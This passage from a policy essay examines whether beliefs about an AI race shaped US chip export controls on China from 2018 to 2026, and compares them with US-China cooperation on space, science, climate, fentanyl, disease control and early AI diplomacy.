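| Oct 2018 | Fujian Jinhua, a memory chip maker | Entity List | Threat to American firms that supply the military; charges of stealing designs followed |
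| 2018–2019 | ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines | Pressure on the Dutch government to withhold a licence | Military uses of advanced chips |
| May 2019 | Huawei | Entity List | Evading sanctions on Iran, alongside fears about telecoms security |
| Oct 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii and other surveillance companies | Entity List | Repression of the Uyghurs |
| May and Aug 2020 | Chips made abroad for Huawei | New licence rules | Huawei's way round the 2019 listing |
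| Dec 2020 | SMIC, China's leading chipmaker | Entity List | Ties to the Chinese military |

Only the surveillance companies were known mainly for AI, and the department listed them for helping the police. None of the department's stated reasons involved a race to build more capable AI.

ZTE could not operate without American chips and halted most of its business within weeks of the ban. After an appeal from Xi, Trump announced that he wanted to save Chinese jobs, and the Commerce Department settled for a $1 billion fine. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but the final version dropped that provision. In 2018, a president could therefore trade away a technology restriction over the objections of hawks in both parties.

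The department went much further against Huawei. The company was still getting chips that its subsidiary HiSilicon designed and a Taiwanese factory made. In 2020 the department required licences for such chips if the factory used American software or machinery to make them. Nearly every advanced chip factory does, so Washington could block sales to Huawei by companies with no other connection to the United States. Gregory Allen wrote in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the rule had devastated HiSilicon and kept it out of the market for several years.

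By the end of 2020 Washington had used all the main techniques of the later AI chip controls: blacklisting companies, claiming jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and denying China chipmaking equipment.

### What the October 2022 rule restricted

Until October 7, 2022, American chip export controls mostly targeted particular companies. That day the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set limits for the whole of China. Allen describes four restrictions that depended on one another. China could not buy the best AI chips, use American software to design its own, buy American equipment to manufacture them, or buy American components to build that equipment. The bureau had told Nvidia in August to stop selling its best chips to China, and critics objected that Chinese chip designers would take over Nvidia's customers there. The other three restrictions were meant to prevent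 that.

| Item | Limit in the October 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| AI chips | At least 300 trillion operations a second, and at least 600 gigabytes a second of communication with other chips |
| Supercomputers | At least 100,000 trillion high-precision calculations a second (or 200,000 trillion at lower precision) within 41,600 cubic feet |
| Equipment for logic chips, which do calculations | Roughly the 16-nanometre generation and newer |
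| Equipment for short-term memory chips | 18 nanometres and newer |
| Equipment for long-term memory chips | 128 layers or more |

The control applied only to chips that met both tests in the first row. A video game console needs fast calculation on one chip, but a data centre that trains AI also needs thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so the second test kept console chips outside the control. The equipment limits aimed to reverse China's progress as well as halt it. SMIC had begun mass-producing 14-nanometre chips only that year, eight years after Intel, and Allen thought the rule was meant to shut down that production line.

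Anyone who wanted to sell the listed goods to China needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. For factories in China owned by American or allied companies, it would instead consider applications one by one. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they sold nothing to those factories.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance as the official reasons for the controls. It cites Chinese supercomputers used in designing nuclear weapons and missiles, and AI that could speed up military decisions or track citizens. It also notes China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. But it treats AI as a way to make armies and police forces more effective, much as Trump's 2017 strategy did, and does not mention AGI or a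 decisive lead.

That doesn't settle what the officials believed. A regulator has to give reasons that fit the law, but it doesn't have to list every reason it has. Allen made this point when he interviewed Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, for CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

### The officials and their reasons

Accounts of the rule repeatedly name four people. Jason Matheny, the founder of Georgetown's CSET, oversaw technology policy at the White House. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, ran the technology team on the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president. Buchanan, a Georgetown professor and CSET fellow, and Chris McGuire, who had directed research for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also joined the NSC staff. Transformer, relying on reporting by *WIRED*, traces the key work to people who had overlapped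 at CSET and the White House science office. Chivvis reports that McGuire and Chhabra led the search for the steps in chipmaking that China could not replace.

The group believed that progress in AI depended heavily on computing power. In 2020, OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, had published measurements showing that language models improve predictably when trained with more computing power. If that continued, small restrictions imposed early would have large effects later. Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* the same year that computing power mattered more than data in AI competition. According to Chivvis, the NSC's technology staff also had informal channels to the leading AI laboratories, and officials saw chip restrictions as essential to winning a race to AGI.

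Chivvis's interviewees were looking back from a time when AGI was widely discussed in Washington, and they had some reason to present themselves as far-sighted. Buchanan's articles show that the belief about computing power, at least, was not hindsight. The evidence about AGI is weaker. In the 2024 interview, Buchanan said the most advanced AI was important for national security but would not say what colleagues had been thinking in 2022. Buchanan said that when they made their case inside the government, China's military use of American chips was indisputable, and "that's kind of all you need".

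Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest public statement of the new aim three weeks before the rule. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he told a meeting of Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. This went beyond the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had asked in 2021 for a lead of at least two generations.

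Little else in the speech was about AI, and nothing in it depended on the idea of AGI. Sullivan mentioned AI as one of several computing technologies and ranked biotechnology and clean energy alongside computing. He cited Russia as evidence that export controls could hurt an enemy, because its army had resorted to chips from dishwashers after that year's sanctions.

The AI argument does explain why Sullivan dropped the two-generation rule. If an old chip is a quarter as fast as a new one, a missile designer with room for one chip has to accept the slower chip, but the owner of a data centre can buy four old ones. Officials told Chivvis that China would soon be able to match advanced chips by combining many older ones, especially if it did not mind the extra cost and electricity. A two-generation lead could therefore be enough for weapons that carry their own chips but might give no advantage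 in training AI.

### What the AI argument added

Without the AI specialists, the administration would probably have continued the earlier policy of adding names to the Entity List and tightening the limits on chipmaking equipment. In April 2021 it had listed seven Chinese supercomputing organizations, including the chip designer Phytium, for supporting the Chinese military. Continuing that policy might have hurt China a great deal over time, since the equipment controls were already heading towards a broader ban.

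The AI argument most clearly influenced the choice of target. Nvidia sold about 95% of the AI chips bought in China, mostly to ordinary companies, and no earlier control had stopped those sales. The rule's limits on chips closely fitted AI. The supercomputer limit measured high-precision arithmetic, which nuclear weapons simulations usually need. The chip limit counted calculations of any precision, including the low-precision kind used to train AI, and the communication test identified chips that work in large groups.

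The AI argument is a weaker explanation for why the rule covered all of China. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university got them through shell companies and kept using them to build leading supercomputers. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which shares civilian technology with the armed forces, made civilian and military uses still harder to separate. Anyone who wanted to keep American chips from the Chinese military had a reason to stop selling them to China altogether, whatever they thought about AI.

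But Washington had put up with such evasion for seven years, because banning ordinary processors throughout China would have cost American companies too much. AI chips had far fewer buyers, and people who expected AI to transform warfare and the economy would accept greater losses to withhold them. They also worried about China's overall AI capability, so even a civilian data centre in Shanghai with no military users mattered to them. The final rule applied even to American companies' data centres in China. The failed Intel ban made a national rule reasonable, and Washington probably thought the rule was worth the cost because of the AI argument.

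The timing of the controls depended on both the AI specialists' preparation and a dispute over Taiwan. The technology staff had settled their approach by the summer of 2021, when the council's senior officials approved it, and had a first plan by the end of that year. The Treasury and Commerce Departments then resisted. Janet Yellen's Treasury distrusted Beijing, but thought that China would catch up anyway and that keeping it dependent on American chips would give Washington leverage, including in negotiations over AI. Chipmakers also fought the plan, in what one NSC official called a "scorched-earth campaign". The debate lasted until Beijing's military response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, which one official said "enabled us to pull the trigger".

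ChatGPT appeared almost eight weeks after the rule, so public excitement about AI was not pushing the administration to act. That makes it more likely that a small group of specialists influenced the decision. But a different group might have introduced similar controls in 2023, after that excitement arrived. In that case, the specialists brought the policy forward by about a year.

The argument about computing power persuaded the staff who wrote the plan, but Biden sided with the NSC for a simpler reason. According to Chivvis, he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. If this older argument about military danger had been enough by itself, the rule could have come in 2015, when the Commerce Department already suspected that supercomputers with American chips were helping China design nuclear weapons. Other things had changed by 2022, including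 the example of Russia and seven more years of evidence about evasion. Even so, the AI argument seems to have produced an earlier and broader rule than hostility alone would have.

Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, praised the scope, scale and timing of the administration's controls. Wolf had run export controls under Obama and was a CSET fellow, so the praise came partly from colleagues.

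### From closing loopholes to selling the H200

Nvidia soon designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that calculated quickly but exchanged data just slowly enough to escape the rule. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the communication test in October 2023 and instead considered a chip's total performance, its performance for its size and whether its maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. The new limits also covered some powerful gaming chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the change as closing loopholes, and the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still gave China's military modernization as the official reason.

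Ideas about AI influenced the last Biden rule much more openly, as the official reasoning shifted from the Chinese army's use of chips to what anyone might do with powerful AI. The AI Diffusion Rule, introduced in January 2025, set licence requirements for advanced chips around the world and also covered the most advanced AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, its stated aim was to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors, while countries that accepted security conditions could still buy large numbers of chips. A former official told Chivvis that the administration was trying to build something like a "nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

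The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had just stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to fit within the 2023 limits, but over the summer it allowed those sales in return for a share of the revenue. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had got around the bureaucracy by making deals directly with the president. When reporters asked Trump that August about selling China a reduced version of Nvidia's next-generation chip, he said he thought Huang was coming to see him about it again.

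On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25% of the money. The new policy also covered a similar AMD chip, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, including enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States and checks on customers.

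The bureau measures a chip's performance by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The 2022 limit on this measure was about 4,800, which equals 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With the concession in the January 2026 rule, the bureau would consider sales of chips rated up to 21,000, more than four times the 2022 limit. A few weeks earlier, officials would have refused almost any such sale.

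Selling chips to China also fit David Sacks's idea of winning the AI race, and he argued that withholding them would only push Beijing to make its own. Yellen's officials had made a similar argument inside the Biden administration and lost. Officials who talked of a race could disagree about chips, as Amodei and Nvidia did, if they had different ideas of what winning meant.

Dropping the Diffusion Rule also left some companies unsure which limits still applied outside China. Quartz (2026) describes a possible gap that might have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance that any company with a Chinese parent still needed a licence, as it had since before the Diffusion Rule.

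### The November 2026 tightening

On November 16, 2026, the bureau tightened its rules on remote access, which lets Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes now have to identify their end users. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of diversion. The bureau did not wait for public comment before issuing the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that it took effect immediately, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives November 19 as the effective date.

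The rule's stated purpose was about AI itself. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the bureau's aim of hindering companies from countries of concern that use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI means super intelligence). Johnson connects the rule to growing concern about AI's dangers in hacking and the design of biological weapons. In 2022 the bureau had justified its controls by describing what the Chinese military and police did with computing power, but by 2026, under a president who had promoted chip sales, it was presenting the training of advanced models as the thing to prevent.

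The rule's immediate trigger was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited" and the latest sign of the affair's influence on policy. Officials had evidently wanted such a rule for some time, and the scandal made it harder to delay.

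Trump suggested that the earlier delay might have been an attempt by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said that he understood both sides. The Commerce Department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports continuing divisions within the administration over chip sales.

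### Who wanted strict controls

Within the executive branch, the people most hostile to Beijing were often not the strictest on chip controls, though we would expect them to be if hostility explained the controls.

| Person or group | View of China | View of advanced AI | Position on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials in Trump's first term | Main rival | One important technology among many | Strict limits on named companies and advanced equipment |
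| Chhabra, Buchanan and McGuire | Main rival | Computing power will compound into a lasting advantage | Strict limits on the whole country |
| Yellen's Treasury | Untrustworthy, but worth trading with | Important, but China will catch up | Narrower limits |
| David Sacks | Opponent in a race | A market to win for American technology | Wider sales |
| Dario Amodei | Danger if it builds powerful AI first | Powerful AI may come soon | Strict limits |
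| Jensen Huang's Nvidia | Market to keep from Chinese competitors | A market to win for American technology | Wider sales |
| Many Republicans in Congress | Main rival | Varied | Strict limits |

Sacks and Chhabra both wanted to beat China, and Yellen's officials thought Beijing often broke its word. They disagreed mostly about whether a lead of a few years would be decisive. Suppose that controls set Chinese AI back by three years but also led China to build its own chip industry ten years sooner. Someone who expects AGI within four years would strongly favor the controls, because the race would be over before the Chinese factories were ready. Someone who expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, would object that the controls help Nvidia's competitors.

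Among officials who dealt with AI between 2021 and early 2026, beliefs about AI therefore predicted positions on chips better than hostility to China did. The comparison rests on a handful of prominent people, and financial interests complicate it. Nvidia profits from selling chips to China, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need them, so each company's view of the future suits its business. Some officials also had careers or investments in technology companies.

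The main evidence against AI arguments having changed the controls comes from Congress. Members of both parties cheered Biden's controls, according to The Wire China, and Republicans wanted more. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend the controls to remote access. Lawler argued that China could "access our tech through the cloud" and so sidestep the law, an argument that does not depend on any view about AGI. Stricter chip bills are also before the Senate. For most members, ordinary hostility to China seems to have been reason enough to support controls that other people had designed.

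Hostility to China also failed to keep the export controls in place when the president wanted something else. Trump rescued ZTE in 2018 and opened the way for H200 sales to China in 2025, and Congress failed to stop him either time. The White House had written the rules that Beijing resented most and could rewrite them, so it could have offered to loosen them in a bargain over AI. Yellen's officials had expected chips to be useful in such a bargain, but Trump instead asked for 25% of the sales.

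## Cooperation with China in fields where AI researchers had no part

AI researchers and companies had nothing to do with Washington's policy on moon rocks, flu samples or fentanyl. If cooperation with China shrank in such fields anyway, hostility to Beijing could evidently reduce cooperation without any talk of an AI race, and it would probably have hindered an AI agreement too. But that inference holds only where Washington cut cooperation, and in several of these fields Beijing cut it.

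### Space

Congress banned NASA from working bilaterally with China in April 2011, while engagement was still official policy. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget, attached the ban to that year's spending law. The clause, printed in Federal Times' *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (2011), forbade NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to spend money on any policy, programme or contract to work with China "bilaterally in any way". It also covered Chinese-owned companies and prevented NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Only a later act of Congress could authorize an exception.

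Wolf explains in a foreword to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026) that he objected to Beijing's human rights abuses, its secrecy and its efforts to acquire foreign technology for its military. Congress had distrusted Chinese rocketry since the 1990s, when it investigated whether American satellite makers had helped China fix its rockets after failed launches. AI had no part in these disputes, as deep learning did not attract wide notice until 2012.

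The Wolf Amendment is a condition on annual spending that Congress has renewed every year under both parties. Later versions let NASA obtain exceptions by certifying, with the FBI's involvement, that an activity poses no security risk. The 2024 wording, which Grassley and Moolenaar (2026) quote in a letter to NASA, requires the agency to notify the FBI and the appropriations committees at least 30 days ahead, giving the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time. Projects that involve several countries are exempt.

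Congress soon showed it would defend the ban. In May 2011 John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, spent about $3,500 of his office's money on a dialogue with Chinese officials. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not use its control of spending to stop the president from conducting diplomacy. Congress's auditors still concluded that the office had broken the law, and that autumn Congress cut the office's budget by about a third.

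The Wolf Amendment's ban ended little cooperation at first because little existed. NASA suspended its one active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on movements inside the Earth, and its working groups with China's space agency. The larger effect was probably to keep new projects from being proposed. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that the ban has completely stalled talks on cooperation between the two space agencies, even though exceptions are legal. According to an analysis cited in Zhang (2026), *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, the paperwork discourages NASA's leaders from suggesting joint projects, however useful. Space Explored also attributes China's absence from the International Space Station to the ban, but the partners had built most of the station without China before the ban began in 2011.

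NASA has reported fewer than 50 certifications since the Wolf Amendment took effect, covering conferences, bilateral meetings and limited work in science and aeronautics. Mike Gold, who chaired an advisory committee on commercial spaceflight, argued at a panel covered by The Space Review that the amendment is not a prohibition, since it requires only FBI certification and notice to Congress. The exceptions he cited were mostly in aviation and Earth science. While the amendment was in force, NASA also coordinated with China to keep their spacecraft orbiting Mars from colliding.

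Sharing Moon samples was a more ambitious attempt at cooperation. China's Chang'e-5 mission brought back rocks and soil in 2020, and NASA later told the researchers it funds that they could apply to study them. SpaceNews called this a rare opening, since Bill Nelson, who ran NASA under Biden, supported the restrictions on working with China. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Stony Brook Researcher Granted Access to Rare Lunar Samples*, NASA got an exemption from Congress for the research but could not agree on loan terms with China's space agency, so the funding ban applied again. Timothy Glotch, a planetary scientist at Stony Brook, had to use other money, some of it from his university. Science (2025) reported that Stony Brook and Brown were among seven institutions in six countries that received samples, while Chinese researchers still could not get NASA's lunar samples.

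American and Chinese scientists meanwhile kept publishing together. The Select Committee searched ten years of papers linked to NASA and found more than 2,000 with possible Chinese ties. Some only used NASA's public data, but the committee identified hundreds that may have broken the law, because NASA counts a paper written only by American and Chinese researchers as bilateral work. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* treats this as a failure of enforcement. The findings also suggest that the ban stopped dealings between governments much more effectively than dealings between scientists.

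The amendment shows that Washington's hostility could end cooperation six years before the official break with engagement, even where AI was not involved. It is weaker evidence of a consensus in 2011, since one determined chairman could add a clause to a spending law that Congress had to pass. Wider support came later. Nelson, a former Democratic senator, called the amendment "adequate", and Payload reports that leaders of the space committees in both chambers back it. The arguments for keeping it are about China in general. Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute, a think tank, says that Beijing values transparency less than Moscow did during the Cold War, when Americans and Soviets docked spacecraft in orbit, and that China's military is involved in its civilian space programme. Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council counters that other export rules already protect American technology, and that small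 space projects could open the way to diplomacy.

In May 2026 the White House budget office cited the Wolf Amendment as a precedent for a much broader rule, which would stop researchers from spending federal grants on collaboration with China and many other countries, including in projects with dozens of partners. Zhang reports a warning that a single Chinese participant could force American scientists out of a large physics experiment. *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold* (Kovac, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties objected to the rule. Congress then blocked it in a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). The votes are weak evidence of lawmakers' views of Beijing, because the law also kept the government open and the rule would rewrite the conditions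 of nearly all federal grants. The block expires on December 11, and AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) urges scientists to press for an extension.

### The science agreement

President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China Science and Technology Agreement in January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments and needed no Senate approval because it is not a treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Government agencies have worked together under it on subjects from farming and weather to basic physics. Presidents renewed it about every five years. The last full renewal before the recent dispute came under Trump in 2018, the year he began the trade war, so Washington's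 turn against engagement did not end the agreement by itself.

The next renewal was due in August 2023. That June, Mike Gallagher, chair of the House Select Committee, and nine other House members wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken asking him to let the agreement expire. They feared that Beijing was using joint research to strengthen its military. Their main example was a 2018 project in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched balloons carrying instruments, which sounded worse after the surveillance balloon of February 2023. All ten signatories were Republicans (Malay Mail, 2023), whereas many Democrats had also backed the committee's creation in January.

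Biden's officials extended the U.S.-China Science and Technology Agreement for six months in August 2023, and for another six in February 2024, while they negotiated new terms. It lapsed on August 27, 2024. On December 13, after Trump had won the election, the two governments signed a protocol that revived it for five years. The Congressional Research Service notes that even supporters of the agreement thought the old text did not reflect the shift to strategic competition or American concerns about Chinese research practices.

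The renewed science and technology agreement covers only basic research. *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the two sides explicitly excluded critical and emerging technologies. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in a Chinese state magazine, lists climate, oceans, geology, air quality and influenza data among the fields that survived. An American official gave earthquake sensor data as an example. The State Department listed added protections for data sharing, intellectual property and the safety of researchers, and the South China Morning Post reports that American agencies will also review projects more closely.

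The renewal of the U.S.-China science and technology agreement still drew protest, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports. But Trump kept the agreement, at least at first. Its text came out in April 2025, three months after he took office, and hardly anyone noticed, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*.

The science pact is the least clear-cut of these comparisons because AI was among the subjects the negotiators removed from it. According to The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*, the exclusion covers technologies related to AI and quantum computing, and Lan adds semiconductors. Arguments about AI may therefore have helped to narrow the pact, which is meant to serve here as an example of cooperation unaffected by them.

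Washington's attitude to Beijing was the same for every subject in the agreement, but negotiators kept earthquakes and flu and dropped AI, so hostility alone did not decide what was excluded. They also dropped quantum computing and semiconductors. People had described all three technologies as contests with China, but the idea of a permanent winner was mainly applied to AI, and hardly anyone had told officials that the first country to build a quantum computer would rule the world. The simplest explanation for the exclusions is that Washington wanted to protect any technology with military and commercial value.

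The State Department promised that the agreement would not help to *develop* critical technologies. This wording leaves unclear whether a joint project to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour would count as development, and a cautious official would probably assume that it would.

### The talks that Beijing suspended

On August 5, 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi landed in Taipei, Beijing announced eight measures in retaliation. It cancelled three military channels: calls between regional commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

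Washington wanted most of these contacts to continue. American officials said in 2023 that Beijing had refused or ignored more than a dozen requests for senior military contacts since 2021. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. In June 2023 Beijing refused a meeting between Austin and the next minister, Li Shangfu, whom Washington had sanctioned in 2018 over arms purchases from Russia. Since 1999 Congress had restricted what the Pentagon could show Chinese officers, but it had not forbidden the talks.

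Military contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke that December, defence officials met in January 2024, and talks on safety at sea restarted in April. Regional commanders spoke by phone in September. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, met his Chinese counterpart in November 2025 and agreed to set up further channels.

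Climate talks resumed sooner, and later stopped for a different reason. In Bali in November 2022, Biden and Xi agreed to restart them, though the balloon affair caused delays. John Kerry, Biden's climate envoy, went to Beijing in July 2023, and the day before the Woodside meeting the two governments published a nonbinding joint statement. They backed tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, and China agreed for the first time that its next national target would cover all greenhouse gases, including methane. In January 2025 Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris climate agreement, as he had during his first term. He objected to climate policy itself, and would presumably have withdrawn whatever he thought of China.

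Work against fentanyl is the best example of cooperation that revived. The drug and its close relatives were killing more than 70,000 Americans a year, and Chinese companies supplied many of the chemicals that Mexican gangs used to make it. At Woodside, Xi agreed to resume cooperation against the trade, and a joint working group met in Beijing in January 2024. That September, China put controls on three of the chemicals.

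In return for China's promise, the Commerce Department removed a forensic institute of China's police from the Entity List the day after the Woodside meeting. The department had listed the institute in 2020 over the repression of the Uyghurs, and Beijing had complained that Washington could not punish its police and ask for their help at the same time. So at the height of congressional hostility to China, a president gave up an export restriction he had inherited, on a subject about which members of Congress felt strongly.

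Trump relied more on pressure. He imposed tariffs over fentanyl in early 2025, raised them to 20%, and halved them that November after Xi promised further action. Both approaches led China to impose new controls on chemicals. Neither government needed to trust the other much, because the United States could see what Chinese regulators published and what American police seized.

### Disease control

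Joint work on disease began to shrink before the pandemic, and both governments contributed to the decline. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) helped China improve its ability to detect new infections. American and Chinese health workers cooperated against Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and 2015. But Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from 47 to about 14 since Trump took office. One of the lost posts belonged to an American who trained Chinese field investigators. It ended in July 2019, a few months before Covid-19 appeared. The CDC attributed the cut to China's growing expertise. That may be true, in which case this cut had little to do with hostility.

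Beijing was becoming less open at the same time. By 2018 it had withheld samples of a dangerous strain of bird flu from American laboratories for more than a year, despite an international arrangement for sharing them. When Covid-19 broke out, it did not accept the CDC's early offers to send a team.

The pandemic ended most of the cooperation that remained. In April 2020 the National Institutes of Health ended a grant that had paid for research on bat viruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and in 2023 the Biden administration barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization, which he accused of deferring to Beijing, and later that year he ended federal support for risky virus experiments in China. The science agreement still covers flu data, a small part of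 the earlier cooperation.

The failure of the United States and China to cooperate on public health is the best evidence from any of these fields that a shared danger does not guarantee cooperation. A virus threatens both countries, and an early warning takes little effort, so cooperation should have been easy. A disaster can even make cooperation harder if each government spends the aftermath blaming the other.

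### What the comparison supports

| Field | Decline | Who cut it | Instrument | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | April 2011 | Washington | Spending ban, renewed yearly | No, apart from fewer than 50 exceptions |
| Disease control | 2017–2020 | Both, Washington more formally | Staff cuts, ended grants; withheld samples | Very little |
| Science agreement | August 2023 to August 2024 | Washington | Short extensions, then a lapse | Yes, narrower, in December 2024 |
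| Climate | August 2022 | Beijing | Suspended talks | Yes, by November 2023; Trump ended it in 2025 |
| Military contacts | August 2022 | Beijing | Cancelled talks and calls | Yes, from December 2023 |
| Fentanyl | August 2022 | Beijing | Suspended cooperation | Yes, from January 2024 |

Beijing made the formal cut in half of these fields. Defenders of the hostility-first view can fairly reply that Pelosi's trip expressed congressional hostility, so Washington helped cause those cuts too. But they usually argue that hostility in Congress shrinks the range of deals Americans will accept. On climate and military safety, it instead provoked Beijing into withdrawing from deals that the White House wanted to keep. An AI dialogue would have faced the same danger.

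The revival of cooperation with China in November 2023 is harder to explain if hostility in Washington was enough to prevent even modest agreements. Military contacts, fentanyl and climate all moved forward within a few days, ten months after the House created its select committee on China and in a year when very few Americans viewed the country favourably. These should not count as three independent pieces of evidence, because one summit produced all of them, and Biden had his own reasons to seek it, as he needed stable relations before an election year.

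None of the recoveries needed a vote in Congress, and neither did the science agreement. By contrast, Congress wrote the restriction on space cooperation into law, and it has outlasted three presidents. Hostility was a much stronger barrier where Congress had to act or had already acted than where a president could decide alone.

The Wolf Amendment also affects AI directly, because it covers the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helped to write the 2025 AI Action Plan. The office's staff cannot spend money on a bilateral project with China, on AI or anything else, without going through certification. The government can avoid the restriction by working through the State Department and the National Security Council, which handled the 2024 talks on AI and are not covered. But the law makes it harder for one of the White House's main sources of technical advice to take part in joint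 work.

These fields differ from AI in what an agreement would require each side to give up. On fentanyl, Washington wanted Beijing to restrain Chinese companies and had no comparable American industry to restrain in return. Calls between military commanders required neither side to give up any capability. A hotline for AI incidents resembles those calls, and Siddiqui and colleagues point to a similar, older case, American and Soviet cooperation to prevent accidental nuclear detonations.

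A limit on building advanced AI is closer to nuclear arms control, where both sides would have to give up something they value. Washington and Beijing held one round of official nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, and Beijing suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had made little progress, largely because China did not want limits while its arsenal was much smaller than America's. AI researchers had nothing to do with that failure, which suggests that a binding limit on AI would have been very unlikely even if nobody had called AI a race. Beijing's reluctance explains the lack of an agreement at least as much as Washington's hostility does.

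This pattern fairly strongly supports the claim that hostility was enough to block joint work on valuable technology, but it hardly supports the claim that hostility ruled out hotlines, exchanges of information or narrow promises. Other fields got such agreements under the same hawkish Congress, so AI should have been able to get them too. Race framing may have delayed or weakened AI agreements, but other explanations also fit. For example, AI had no forty-year-old agreement to renew and no established meetings to resume.

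The fentanyl bargain is the hardest case for people who think that framing AI as a race with a permanent winner changed nothing. Biden lifted an export restriction on a Chinese police laboratory to get China's cooperation on a drug that was killing Americans, and no comparable offer on chips followed. Part of the difference is surely that the laboratory matters less than a country's supply of advanced chips, but it also matters that nobody had persuaded Washington that fentanyl was a race of that kind.

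## What presidents agreed with Beijing on AI, 2023–2026

Joe Biden and Donald Trump both made promises to Beijing about AI, which they could do without asking Congress. Their promises are a test of whether Washington's hostility could stop a president who wanted a deal. A major limit of this test is that neither proposed that the two countries restrict building advanced AI, so nobody knows how Congress would have responded if one had.

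### Biden's promises

On November 1, 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and promised to study the risks together. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, the host, had invited China over objections from some in his own party. Signing carried little political risk for Biden, because the declaration placed no obligations on American companies. It also changed little between Washington and Beijing. China did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the Biden administration left China out of the network of government AI safety institutes it convened that November.

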